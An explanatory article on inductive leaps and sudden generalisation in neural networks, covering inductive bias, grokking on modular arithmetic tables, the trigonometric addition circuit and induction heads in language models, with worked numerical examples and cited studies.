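# Inductive leaps in large language models: how sudden generalisation arises and how it is measured

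## What an inductive leap is, and why examples alone do not settle it

An inductive leap is a step from observed examples to correct or systematic behaviour on cases the examples do not cover. A child makes one by working out what "seven" means without a separate lesson, knowing only "one", "two" and "three". A language model does the same when it applies a grammatical rule to a kind of sentence absent from its training text. The learner can also infer a wrong rule and apply it consistently to every new case.

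### How a language model is trained

A language model is a program that takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. Those probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers that start at random values. During training, the model predicts the next token of a real text, and the training program shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that makes the actual next token more probable.

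Training adjusts a model to lower its average loss over a great many tokens. The loss for a single token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is 1 for a probability of one half, 10 for a probability of 1/1,024, and 0 for a probability of 1. The formula has no term for grammar or arithmetic, so a model learns such things only as far as they help it predict.

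Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass tokens through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, components that select which earlier tokens to draw information from.

Language models are first pretrained on a very large body of text, then fine-tuned on a smaller, chosen set. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes this process in full for models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens and was followed by two shorter stages on selected text, the first of which used 100 billion tokens. These three stages took about 47 days for the larger model, compared with about nine days for the later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The team also released intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training that researchers need in order to find when an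 ability appeared.

Chance also affects the outcome of training. A number called the seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as the starting parameters, and two runs that differ only in their seeds can produce different models. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides runs with ten seeds at each of five model sizes so that researchers can measure how much the seed matters. It found that pretraining is largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions.

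Loss on the training text can fall because the model has found a pattern or because it has stored the text. Researchers therefore keep some examples out of training and use them only for testing. These held-out examples can distinguish the two explanations only if they differ from the training data. *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (2026) describes a case where most did not. The networks had learned small artificial languages from a few strings. For one language, the test set held a million samples but only ten distinct strings, and nearly 96% of the samples were "a" or "aa", both of which the network had seen in training, so a network that had only memorised would have scored very well. Comparisons of held-out loss must also use the same test set. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on training a Tamil-first language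 model, notes that the held-out losses of its two pretraining stages are not comparable because each stage had its own mix of documents.

### Why a learner without bias cannot leap

Clean held-out data can show whether a learner has generalised, but not how generalisation is possible. In *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980), the computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued that a learner with no preference among the rules that fit its examples has no basis for classifying a case it has not seen.

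A small example is enough to check this. Take three yes/no inputs, A, B and C. They combine into eight cases. A rule answers yes or no to each case, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Now label five cases. The answer is yes when only A holds and when A and C hold; it is no when nothing holds, when only B holds and when only C holds. Three cases remain unseen, and 2³ = 8 rules fit all five labels:

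| A rule that fits all five labels | B and C | A and B | A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, and not B | no | no | no |
| A, except when B holds without C | no | no | yes |
| A, except when B and C both hold | no | yes | no |
| A | no | yes | yes |
| If B holds, yes only for C without A; otherwise copy A | yes | no | no |
| If B holds, copy C; otherwise copy A | yes | no | yes |
| Either A, or B with C, but not both | yes | yes | no |
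| A, or B with C | yes | yes | yes |

Each column of answers has four yeses and four noes, so a learner that keeps every rule consistent with the labels so far and takes a majority vote gets a tie on every unseen case. More labels do not break the tie for the cases still unseen. After seven labels, two rules remain, and they give opposite answers for the eighth case. The same holds for any number of inputs.

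Most people would pick the fourth rule, "A", and they may well be right, but the other rules fit the five labels too. When many rules fit the same examples but differ on new cases, the problem is called underdetermination. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one of those rules. Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli wrote that methods of learning from examples all rely on some inductive bias to guide the inductive leap.

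A bias can restrict the rules a learner considers. If it considers only rules with a single input, only "A" remains here. A bias can also rank rules, for instance by placing shorter ones above longer ones. But a rule's length depends on the language it is written in. Suppose a language has no word for A, but has a word, D, for "either A, or B with C, but not both". In that language the seventh rule is "D", and "A" is written "either D, or B with C, but not both". *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) makes the general point that a change of encoding can make a short hypothesis long and a long one short.

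A useful learner does not have to start with few rules. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) restates the standard result that, when test cases come from the same source as the training examples, the guarantee on how well a learner generalises depends on the logarithm of the number of rules under consideration. A set of rules a million times larger adds only about 20 to that term. At the extreme, Mitchell's learner admits every rule, so the base-2 logarithm equals the number of cases (8, for the 256 rules above), and the guarantee becomes useful only once the learner has seen roughly all the cases. The result also assumes that new cases resemble the old ones, and inductive leaps often involve cases that do not.

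### The same gap in language

Real text has gaps like this. In the simplest case, described in *Words as Difference Makers* (2026), two tokens always occur together in the same order, so nothing in the data indicates which of them matters to what follows.

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, studied such a gap by training small transformers to turn statements into questions. "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" Moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front produces this question. The second rule is correct English, but every question in training fitted both. The rules gave different questions for the test sentences. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the first-verb rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

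Across 50 seeds, every model scored 100% on held-out ambiguous sentences. On the sentences that separated the right rule from the wrong one, the runs that had settled scored either 100% or 0%. Ordinary held-out data could not have shown which rule a model had learned. A score of 0% is also a sort of leap, because the model applied the wrong rule every time to sentences unlike those it had trained on.

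The preference depended on a second task, in which the models practised copying statements word for word. When none of these statements had a clause in the middle, as in "the unicorn who doesn't sing", the models failed to learn the correct rule with all 50 random seeds. When every statement had one, the models strongly favoured the correct rule. The copying examples changed which rule the models favoured, even though the rules fitted the question task equally well. A language model's inductive bias on one task may therefore depend partly on the rest of its training data.

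### What a perfect training score leaves open

The classic demonstration that a network's fit to its training examples reveals little about the rule it has learned came from image recognition. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, used CIFAR10, a set of small pictures in ten classes such as cats and ships. They replaced the training labels with random ones, so the labels had no relation to the pictures. A network called Inception, with about 1.6 million parameters, still reached 100% accuracy on the training pictures, but scored 9.78% on test pictures, about the same as guessing. When trained on the true labels with the same settings, the network also reached 100% on the training pictures, and scored 85.75% on the test pictures.

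Training accuracy was therefore identical for a network that had memorised pure noise and one that had learned to recognise ships. Memorising increased training time by only a small constant factor. In a further experiment with only some of the labels randomised, the networks still fitted the training data perfectly, and their test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. Evidently a network can learn the pattern in its data and memorise the exceptions at the same time, so there may be no single answer to whether a whole model has memorised or generalised.

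The result came from image classifiers of a decade ago, but the puzzle it raised is still open. In classical theory, a model generalises well because it has only a limited set of rules available, but a network that can fit random labels has no such limit. A popular reply is that training favours the simplest of the rules that fit. Something close to this has been proved for linear models, where the usual training method ends at the solution with the smallest weights. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem connects the simplicity of an individual model with success on new cases, and that people have used the word "simplicity" in place of such a theorem. If they are right, researchers have to find out by experiment which rules a large network favours.

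### The child who learns to count

The standard example of an inductive leap in psychology is learning to count, and there is a worked-out account of why this leap might be abrupt. Children can recite "one, two, three" up to six or beyond before they know what the words mean. According to *Bootstrapping in a language of thought* (Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman, 2012), they then spend about a year learning the first three or four meanings one at a time. At around three and a half, they seem to grasp all the rest at once.

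The early words also fit more than one rule. They are consistent with ordinary counting, but equally with a system that starts again after ten, so that "eleven" means one. Piantadosi and colleagues modelled the child as a learner choosing among short programs that take a set of objects and return a number word. A program's probability is proportional to its prior probability times the probability it assigns to the words heard so far. The prior is lower for longer programs, with a further penalty for programs that call themselves, as counting does ("take one away, count what is left, say the next word").

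With little data, the learner favours a program that covers only "one", because it is short. As examples accumulate, the counting program's better fit outweighs the penalty for its complexity. The evidence builds up gradually, but no program lies halfway between giving each word a separate meaning and counting, so the learner's best guess switches all at once. After 200 examples, the counting program was roughly 59,000 times as probable as one covering the first three words. Given data from a system that restarts after five, the same learner acquired that system, so ordinary counting was not built in. The model does not predict the age at which the switch happens, because that depends on how heavily the researchers chose to penalise self-reference.

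Researchers disagree about whether children really leap. *Does learning to count involve a semantic induction?* (2011) found that many of the 84 children it tested, all of whom could already count out sets correctly, did not know that neighbouring number words differ by one. The children did best with small numbers. Wege, Gilmore and Inglis (2025), in *Children's Early Understanding of the Successor Function*, asked 40 children to drop blocks one by one into a bin where they could not see them. Nearly all the children who had not yet mastered counting could do this up to the highest number they knew, which suggests that they grasped "one more" number by number. A child could therefore improve suddenly on the usual test while showing slow growth on a finer one.

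Chang and Bisk (2025), in *Model Successor Functions*, extended the comparison to machine learning and stated that deep-learning models show no such leap in counting. They based this on experiments they published in 2024, so it is a finding about networks of that time.

### Three things called a leap

On the traditional account, a child learning to count changes suddenly and gains an understanding that applies very widely. In work on language models, suddenness and breadth do not always occur together, and "sudden" also has another meaning.

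A model can improve abruptly during training. The best-known case is grokking, in which a network generalises long after it has fitted its training examples. It can be detected in a single run by applying the same held-out test to closely spaced checkpoints. With few checkpoints, a gradual rise would look like a jump. Qin and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 2,000 steps in runs of 300,000 steps.

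Researchers call an ability emergent when smaller models perform near chance level and larger ones perform well above it. This compares separate, finished models, so none of them need have improved suddenly during training. Measuring emergence therefore requires models of several sizes, and several seeds at each size. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) shows why, using the question-formation task. On one training mix, three-layer models clustered around 70% accuracy on the separating sentences, while most six-layer models reached 100% and some scored 0%. Someone who trained a single model of each size could have reported that accuracy leapt or collapsed with size, depending on the seed.

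Finally, a model may generalise much more widely than anyone expected, as when fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples changes its behaviour on unrelated requests. This need not be sudden. The change could spread steadily throughout training, and a plot against training time would then show nothing unusual. The quantity to measure is how far from the training examples the behaviour still holds. For problems with a natural order of difficulty, such as longer strings or more deeply nested brackets, Chang and Bisk propose training up to one level and taking a weighted sum of the errors at every harder level. Most uses of language have no such order, so researchers have to pick test sets of visibly different kinds and run the model on them before and after fine-tuning. Whether a result is unexpected also depends on who expected what, so the finding is firmer where researchers wrote down a forecast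 first.

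## Small networks that generalise long after memorising

Abrupt generalisation is easiest to study on a task small enough that every case can be listed. Researchers can train a network on some of the cases, test it on all the others, and examine its internals to see which rule it learned. Power, Burda and colleagues introduced the term grokking in *Grokking* (2022), which describes an experiment of this kind.

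### Filling in a table modulo 97

Each task was to fill in the missing entries of a table for combining two symbols, like a multiplication table. In the best-known run, the symbols stood for the numbers 0 to 96 and the operation was division modulo 97. Arithmetic modulo 97 wraps round after 96, so 96 + 1 = 0. Dividing x by y means finding the number that gives x when multiplied by y, so 1/2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which wraps round to 1. Division by zero has no answer, so the table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries. Power and colleagues trained the network on a random half of them and held out the rest.

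The network was a transformer with two layers and about 400,000 parameters, not counting those that turn tokens into lists of numbers. It received every number as an arbitrary token, so the tokens themselves did not show that 5 comes after 4, or that either is a number. It could learn about the symbols only from the equations.

Training accuracy was close to perfect before step 1,000, where a step is one adjustment of the network's parameters. Held-out accuracy stayed near chance, about 1%, until roughly step 100,000, and approached 100% only near step 1,000,000. Held-out loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it began to fall, so the network seemed to be getting worse during that period.

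The delay depended heavily on the amount of training data. With plenty of data, training and held-out accuracy rose more or less together. Long delays appeared when the training set was barely large enough for the network to generalise in the steps allowed. Power and colleagues measured this on a table whose entries give the result of doing one rearrangement of five objects after another, for all 120 possible rearrangements. When 25–30% of the entries were used for training, removing one percentage point increased the median time to 99% held-out accuracy by 40–50%. At that rate, removing five points would make the time five to eight times as long.

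Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, found a less steep relation between the share of data used for training and the time to generalise. Kataria fitted a formula to 297 runs on modular addition and division, trained on 30% to 97% of the table. Doubling the share of data cut the time to generalise by a factor of about four, while doubling the network's width cut it by a factor of only about 1.2. By this formula, going from 30% to 25% would lengthen the time by a factor of only 1.5. The tasks and networks differed from the earlier ones, but the formula probably also understates how steeply the time rises near the minimum, because it leaves out 59 runs that did not generalise within 150,000 steps.

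Weight decay also made a large difference. It shrinks each of the network's weights (its parameters) by a small fraction at every training step, in addition to the usual update that lowers the loss. On the rearrangement table, Power and colleagues found that the network needed less than half as many training entries with weight decay as with most other changes to the training method. They left weight decay out of the well-known division run to show how late generalisation can begin.

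### What a logarithmic axis does to the picture

The plot of that run has a logarithmic time axis, on which every tenfold increase takes up the same width. The flat stretch, from step 1,000 to step 100,000, fills two of these widths, and the climb from there to step 1,000,000 fills one, so the run looks like a long wait followed by a steep rise.

Counting steps reverses the proportions, since the flat stretch lasts about 99,000 steps and the climb up to 900,000. On a linear axis, the flat stretch would fill the first tenth of the plot, and held-out accuracy would rise across the rest.

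The logarithmic axis is still a reasonable way to show the delay, because equal distances on it represent equal ratios. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines the grokking delay as a ratio, the time to reach good test performance divided by the time to fit the training data. For the division run, that ratio is around 1,000. The plot is much weaker evidence that test performance rose quickly once it began to climb.

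### Tables that networks memorised and never filled in

Power and colleagues' networks never generalised on some operations. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they only memorised the training data, even when it made up 95% of the table. The formula's complexity doesn't seem to explain this, because networks did generalise on a rule that divides when y is odd and subtracts when y is even, and they were given only symbols, not the formula.

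Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares*. They took the table for addition modulo 97 and shuffled the names of its rows, columns and answers. Shuffling leaves the table's structure unchanged, but one shuffled table has 9,118 terms when written as a polynomial. In all 30 runs on shuffled tables, the network memorised the training entries and then generalised, with a median final held-out accuracy of 100%. The team also built random tables whose only constraint was that every symbol occurs once in each row and column. These tables had equally long polynomials, but in all 24 runs the network fitted the training entries and ended below 0.14% accuracy on the held-out ones.

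The outcome therefore depended on the regularity of the table and not on the length of the formula. Gu and colleagues also proved that the chance of any learner filling in such a random table to a fixed accuracy, given a fixed share of its entries, shrinks to zero as the table grows. This is Mitchell's problem again, because too many tables fit the entries seen so far. The proof does not explain why x³ + xy² + y in particular fails. *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking* (2026) addresses that question with a theorem that sorts modular polynomials into learnable and non-learnable ones.

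### Addition on a circle

High held-out accuracy shows that a network has some rule that works. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113 and worked out the rule it had learned. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs for training. Each step used the whole training set, so one step was one epoch (a full pass over the data). The network fitted its training pairs early and generalised after about 10,000 epochs.

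The algorithm they found in its weights treats numbers as angles. Pick a whole number k, called a frequency, and place each number n on a circle at the angle 2πkn/P, where P is the modulus. Going past P − 1 then brings you back to the start, which is exactly how modular arithmetic behaves, and adding two numbers amounts to adding their angles. The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, and combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

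cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

The network then gives every possible answer c a score, the cosine of the angle for a + b − c. A cosine is largest, at 1, when the angle is a whole number of turns, so the score peaks when c equals a + b modulo P.

Take P = 7, a = 3 and b = 6, with k = 1. One seventh of a turn is 51.4°, so 3 sits at 154.3° and 6 at 308.6°. The first identity gives (−0.90 × 0.62) − (0.43 × −0.78) = −0.22 and the second gives 0.97, which are the cosine and sine of 102.9°. That is the position of 2, and 3 + 6 = 9 does wrap round to 2. The scores for all seven answers, at each of the three possible frequencies, are these:

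| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

One frequency is enough to identify the right answer, but 1 and 3 score fairly close to it. Adding frequencies widens the gap because the right answer scores 1 at every frequency, while the wrong answers' scores partly cancel. This matters more with 113 numbers, where the closest wrong answer scores 0.998 at any single frequency. The network that Nanda and colleagues examined used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

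The best evidence came from deleting parts of the network's output. Deleting the five key frequencies reduced performance to chance. Keeping only those frequencies cut the loss by 70%, so the rest of the output had been making the predictions slightly worse. Both results are hard to explain if the network was using some other method.

Other networks may do the sums differently. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) looked for the circle in a transformer with 11,856 parameters, trained on sums modulo 10 or less. Ootani did not find it in the vectors for the digits, although the answers followed a periodic pattern in the runs that generalised.

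### Gradual change and sudden accuracy

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could look for when it began to form during training. They defined two progress measures, quantities computed from a model's internals that change gradually before its behaviour jumps. Restricted loss is the loss computed with only the key frequencies kept in the network's scores. When it falls, the trigonometric algorithm alone is giving better predictions. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs with only the key frequencies removed. Removing them should do little damage if the network has merely stored those pairs, so a rising excluded loss means that the network has come to rely on the algorithm even for pairs it had memorised.

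The two measures divided training into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Held-out loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising | 0–1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | low | high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

The circuit, the part of the network that carries out the algorithm, formed over about 8,000 epochs without any visible sign in training loss or held-out loss. During cleanup, weight decay removed the memorised solution, which needs larger weights than the circuit. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which built on this work, describes the memorised part as noise that hampers the general algorithm until the algorithm can compete with it.

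Accuracy hides this kind of build-up because it measures only whether the right answer has the highest score. In the table for P = 7, the right answer scores 3.5 higher than every other answer when the algorithm is at full strength. Suppose that on held-out pairs, what remains of memorisation gives some wrong answer a score about 2 higher than the right answer's, and that the algorithm grows steadily from nothing. The right answer then gains the highest score when the algorithm reaches 57% of full strength. If the initial gaps all lie between 1.9 and 2.1, accuracy rises from 0 to 100% while the algorithm grows from 54% to 60% of full strength. *On Grokking and the Dynamics of Generalization* (2026) proves a result of this form for a simplified model. The model's expected loss on new cases falls smoothly throughout, but almost all the cases can change from wrong to right within an arbitrarily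 short interval.

This cannot be the full explanation for the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, because its held-out loss also dropped suddenly, and loss has no such threshold. The weights also shrank faster during cleanup than before it. Their conclusion that grokking is gradual "rather than being a sudden shift" therefore fits the building of the circuit better than the removal of what the network had memorised.

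Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) give more direct evidence that one network can hold both a stored list and a general rule. In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, they trained networks on half of a modular addition table after replacing 35% of the training answers with random ones. Without weight decay, a network could fit nearly all the training answers, including the false ones, and still score close to 100% on held-out pairs. Some neurons in its middle layer had weights that followed a periodic pattern, and the others did not. Removing the least periodic neurons made the network reproduce fewer of the false answers but left held-out accuracy high. Removing the most periodic ones ruined held-out accuracy, but the network still reproduced the false answers. With enough weight decay, the non-periodic neurons almost disappeared, and the network gave the correct sum even for pairs whose training answer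 was false.

The studies disagree on whether weight decay is necessary. Nanda and colleagues found that their networks never generalised without it or some other restraint on the weights, but the network in the 2022 division run generalised without either. That run probably used small random batches of examples, and Power and colleagues had found that the resulting noise helps. Noise cannot be essential either, because Doshi and colleagues' networks generalised with neither weight decay nor random batches. Whether weight decay is needed seems to depend on the set-up.

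### Other data and other learners

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced the delay between memorising and generalising on non-arithmetic data, mainly by using larger initial weights and a smaller training set than usual. When they scaled up the initial weights and cut a training set of handwritten digits from 60,000 images to 1,000, test accuracy improved long after the network had fitted its examples. A network that classified film reviews, starting from weights six times the normal size, fitted 1,000 reviews within about 100 steps and began to generalise around step 1,000, though less sharply. In a network that predicted a property of molecules, tripling the initial weights produced a sudden drop in test loss near step 10,000. With normal initial weights, neither the review network nor the molecule network showed a delay.

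They could also remove the delay between memorising and generalising. On addition modulo 113, they started a transformer with somewhat smaller weights than normal and held their overall size constant during training. Training and held-out accuracy then rose almost together. In ordinary training on the same task, the time to generalise was roughly inversely proportional to the strength of weight decay. This fits their view that the delay is the time the weights take to shrink to a suitable size.

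These experiments show that researchers can produce or remove the delay, so it seems less likely to be a property of arithmetic. But they are poor evidence that the delay occurs in everyday training, where researchers don't deliberately enlarge the initial weights. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) makes this objection and adds that attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic settings had so far failed.

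Models other than neural networks can also generalise long after memorising. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found the delay in linear regression using a contrived setup. They used two training points, added three irrelevant inputs, and started with a weight of 0.9 on each irrelevant input and 0.0005 on the useful one. The model fitted the two points early, but its held-out accuracy caught up only at around epoch 2,000, as a penalty on large weights took effect. Without the penalty there was no delay. They found the same pattern in Gaussian processes, a statistical method that predicts new values from their similarity to known ones, without needing special starting values. In small neural networks trained on arithmetic tasks, adding more random, useless inputs lengthened the delay, and the growth looked roughly exponential.

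*Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) reports a result closer to the original effect. Recursive Feature Machines, which use neither neural networks nor gradient descent, went from near-zero to perfect test accuracy on modular arithmetic by gradually learning features suited to the task.

A delay between memorising and generalising is, on its own, weak evidence that a model has learned a rule. *Grokking in Linear Estimators* (2023) derives such a delay for simple linear models, where it means only that training loss falls below a chosen threshold sooner than test loss does. For the modular addition networks, the evidence for a learned rule comes from analysing their internal workings.

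### Differences between architectures and between runs

It was unclear for some years whether transformers are special in this respect, because researchers had trained different kinds of network in different ways. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (Manir and Rupa, 2026) compared them with plain feed-forward networks, which have no attention heads, on addition modulo 97 with 20% of the pairs in training. With the best weight decay for each, the plain networks took an average of 26,800 steps to generalise after fitting their training data, and the transformers took 50,800. Each average came from only five seeds, and the transformers varied so much (standard deviation 38,745 steps) that the difference could be chance. Manir and Rupa also examined one transformer and two plain networks that had generalised. All three represented the numbers as vectors built largely from a few frequencies,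 as in the circle algorithm.

Weight decay had a much clearer effect. The plain networks did best at a setting of 0.001. At 0.00001 they memorised the training data but did not generalise within 400,000 steps, and at 0.002 they could not fit the training data. This weakens the study's finding that four-layer networks consistently fail to grok, because the four-layer networks in that comparison were trained at 0.002 and never memorised anything. With lighter weight decay, a faster learning rate and wider layers, four-layer networks generalised with all five seeds.

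In the study's baseline run, held-out accuracy stayed at 19.9% before the jump. This is well above chance, which is about 1%, although Manir and Rupa call it near chance. The network's design probably explains the difference. It adds the vectors for the two numbers before doing anything else, so 3 + 6 and 6 + 3 look identical to the rest of the network. With a random 20% of the pairs in training, about 20% of the held-out pairs are mirror images of training pairs, and the network gets those right because it has memorised the training pairs.

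Delayed generalisation also occurs in other architectures. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) found it in LSTM and Mamba networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. The weight decay at which it appeared varied about tenfold across the five configurations the paper compared.

A single run can be very misleading. Ootani used ten or more seeds for most comparisons and counted a run as a success if it reached 70% held-out accuracy. Changing only the number of processor threads, which alters the order in which rounding errors accumulate, reversed the outcome of 49 of 300 runs but did not detectably change the overall success rate. On one task, ab + cd modulo 10, none of ten runs generalised when trained on about 8% of the cases, four did with 20%, and all ten did with 30%. Someone who had tried only the smallest training set could have concluded that a network of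 that size could not learn the task.

### Closed tables and thousands of passes

The inductive leap in the arithmetic experiments is narrow. The full table has only about ten thousand entries, and the numbers in the held-out equations also appear in training equations, in other combinations. A network that has grokked addition modulo 97 can fill in every missing entry in the table, but it has no token for 97 and cannot add with a different modulus.

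These small networks train on the same few thousand examples many times. With batches of 512, the usual size in the experiments of 2022, a million steps on half the division table make about 110,000 passes over the data. Pretraining usually covers most of its text once or a few times, so a language model may never go through the long training on already-fitted examples during which the small networks generalise. Liu and colleagues had seen no clear sign of grokking in large language models by 2022, though others have since reported similar effects in them.

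Computing the progress measures, restricted and excluded loss, requires the list of key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues read off the finished network. The list does not carry over to other networks, since the three that Manir and Rupa examined favoured different frequencies. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their measures could not predict when the jump would come, a problem that work on early detection approaches with other signals. The measures are also specific to this kind of arithmetic. To build an equivalent for a rule of grammar, researchers would first have to analyse a network that had already learned the rule.

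## What saved checkpoints of language models show

Nobody can list every case a language model might have to handle, so researchers usually track one ability at a time across a series of saved checkpoints. The best-studied is the simple ability to continue a sequence that has started to repeat.

### Heads that continue a repeated sequence

Suppose a transformer has read the tokens A B C A B. If the sequence is repeating, C comes next. An induction head is an attention head that makes this prediction by finding the token that followed B earlier. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that adds information about the previous token to each token's vector, so the vector for C includes the information that B came before it. At the second B, the induction head uses this information to attend to C and raises the probability that C comes next.

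Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, identified induction heads by giving models a sequence of random tokens and then the same sequence again. Knowing which words usually go together doesn't help with random tokens, so a head that predicts the second copy must be following a rule that works for any tokens, which is a small inductive leap.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measures how much models gain from having more text to look back on, which it calls in-context learning. Its score compares the average loss on the 500th token of a passage with the average loss on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, the 500th token's loss was less than 0.15 lower until the model had read about 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion tokens the difference was about 0.4, and it stayed there for the rest of training. For the large models, the whole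 change took perhaps 1–2% of training. These figures use natural logarithms, so a difference of 0.4 means the 500th token gets about 1.5 times the probability of the 50th, on a geometric average.

Induction heads formed in the same period, and the change was large enough to show as a bump in the overall loss curve. Single-layer models, in which one head cannot build on another, had no induction heads and very little in-context learning. In the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, the larger models became much better at completing "Dursleys" once the name had already appeared. They became worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because the copying rule favoured "Dursley", which had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

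Matching dates are weak evidence of a cause. Olsson and colleagues point out that models may learn at this time to combine heads across layers in general, which would make induction heads possible along with much else. They therefore changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. An attention head chooses where to look by comparing the current token with a vector, called a key, for each earlier token. In the modified models, each head used a mixture of a token's own key and the key of the token before it:

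new key for token j = s × (key for token j) + (1 − s) × (key for token j − 1)

The model learns the value of s, between 0 and 1. With this change, C carries a trace of B without help from an earlier layer. One-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier. Changing the conditions for induction heads therefore also changed in-context learning, which is much better evidence of a link between them than their shared timing.

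In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues did not run this test on their largest models, and they describe the evidence for those models as mainly correlational. Induction heads are still the standard example in this field. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, uses them as a case study in three chapters.

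### Why the ability to copy arrives suddenly

The head that marks each token with its predecessor and the head that uses the mark are probably of little use without each other. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied how such parts come to work together in a two-layer transformer. Each training sequence showed two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, then showed one of the characters again, and the network had to give its label. The researchers assigned labels at random in every sequence, so memorising which label went with which character was useless.

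The network first learned to choose between the two labels it was shown, which gave 50% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing among all five labels. Accuracy stayed at 50% for a while, then rose suddenly to 99.99%. The network also did well on characters it had not seen in training.

Singh and colleagues then repeated the training while holding some parts of the network's computation fixed, to watch the other parts develop separately. They found three parts that each improved smoothly, but whose interaction seems to cause the sudden change. One part copies the chosen label to the output, a step that earlier researchers had mostly assumed to be easy.

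So behaviour can change sharply even if no component does. The components do have to interact, because adding gradual curves gives another gradual curve. Suppose an ability depends on the product of three parts that each grow steadily from 0 to 1. The last third of the growth period then produces about 70% of the ability. The change in a real model could be steeper if progress in one part speeds up the others.

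The same experiments show that tests that remove one head at a time can underestimate a head's importance. The network developed several induction heads, and removing the strongest lowered accuracy by only about 1%. Yet that head could reach 98% accuracy when it was the only one left in its layer.

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified transformer on a minimal copying task. They found that the time until an induction head appears grows with the square of the input length, so if the length doubled, it would take about four times as long.

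Language models can also learn grammar in steps, with a change inside the model coming before the change in behaviour. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, studied masked language models, which predict hidden words from the text on both sides. The first jump was in how strongly the models' attention heads linked grammatically related words. This linking then levelled off while the loss kept falling steeply, and the models' scores on grammar tests rose in a second jump. Both jumps remained when the researchers used continuous measures instead of counting right and wrong answers, so the scoring method had not created them.

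### The same ability at different times, or never

Models that differ only in their random seeds can acquire the same ability at very different times. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested Pythia models, a public family with many saved checkpoints, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. In one task, the model read a string of tokens, then the same string with the last token missing, and had to supply that token. The researchers counted the ability as present if the right token was the model's top prediction at the end of training, and dated it to the first checkpoint where the right token was the top prediction.

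All ten seeds learned to complete the string at 160 million and 410 million parameters, but some seeds at the smaller sizes never did. Earlier work had found that final scores can form two separate peaks across seeds. In these checkpoints, the point in training at which the ability appeared also varied widely between seeds, although larger models acquired it earlier on average.

Baherwani and colleagues then tested what had kept the ability from appearing earlier. They recorded each head's attention pattern in the first checkpoint that had the ability and imposed it on the same head in the checkpoint just before, without changing any parameters. After finding the 16 heads for which this helped most, they copied all 16 patterns at once.

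The earlier checkpoint then assigned the correct token most of the probability that the later one did. Evidently, it could already do the rest of the task and lacked only the right attention patterns. In the string-copying task, one of these heads had learned to attend to the previous token and another to the token to be copied, much like the pair Olsson and colleagues described.

However, this made the ability appear only one checkpoint earlier, which is usually 1,000 steps out of 143,000. The researchers also chose the 16 heads using the same test item they used to measure the improvement, so some of the effect may be specific to that item.

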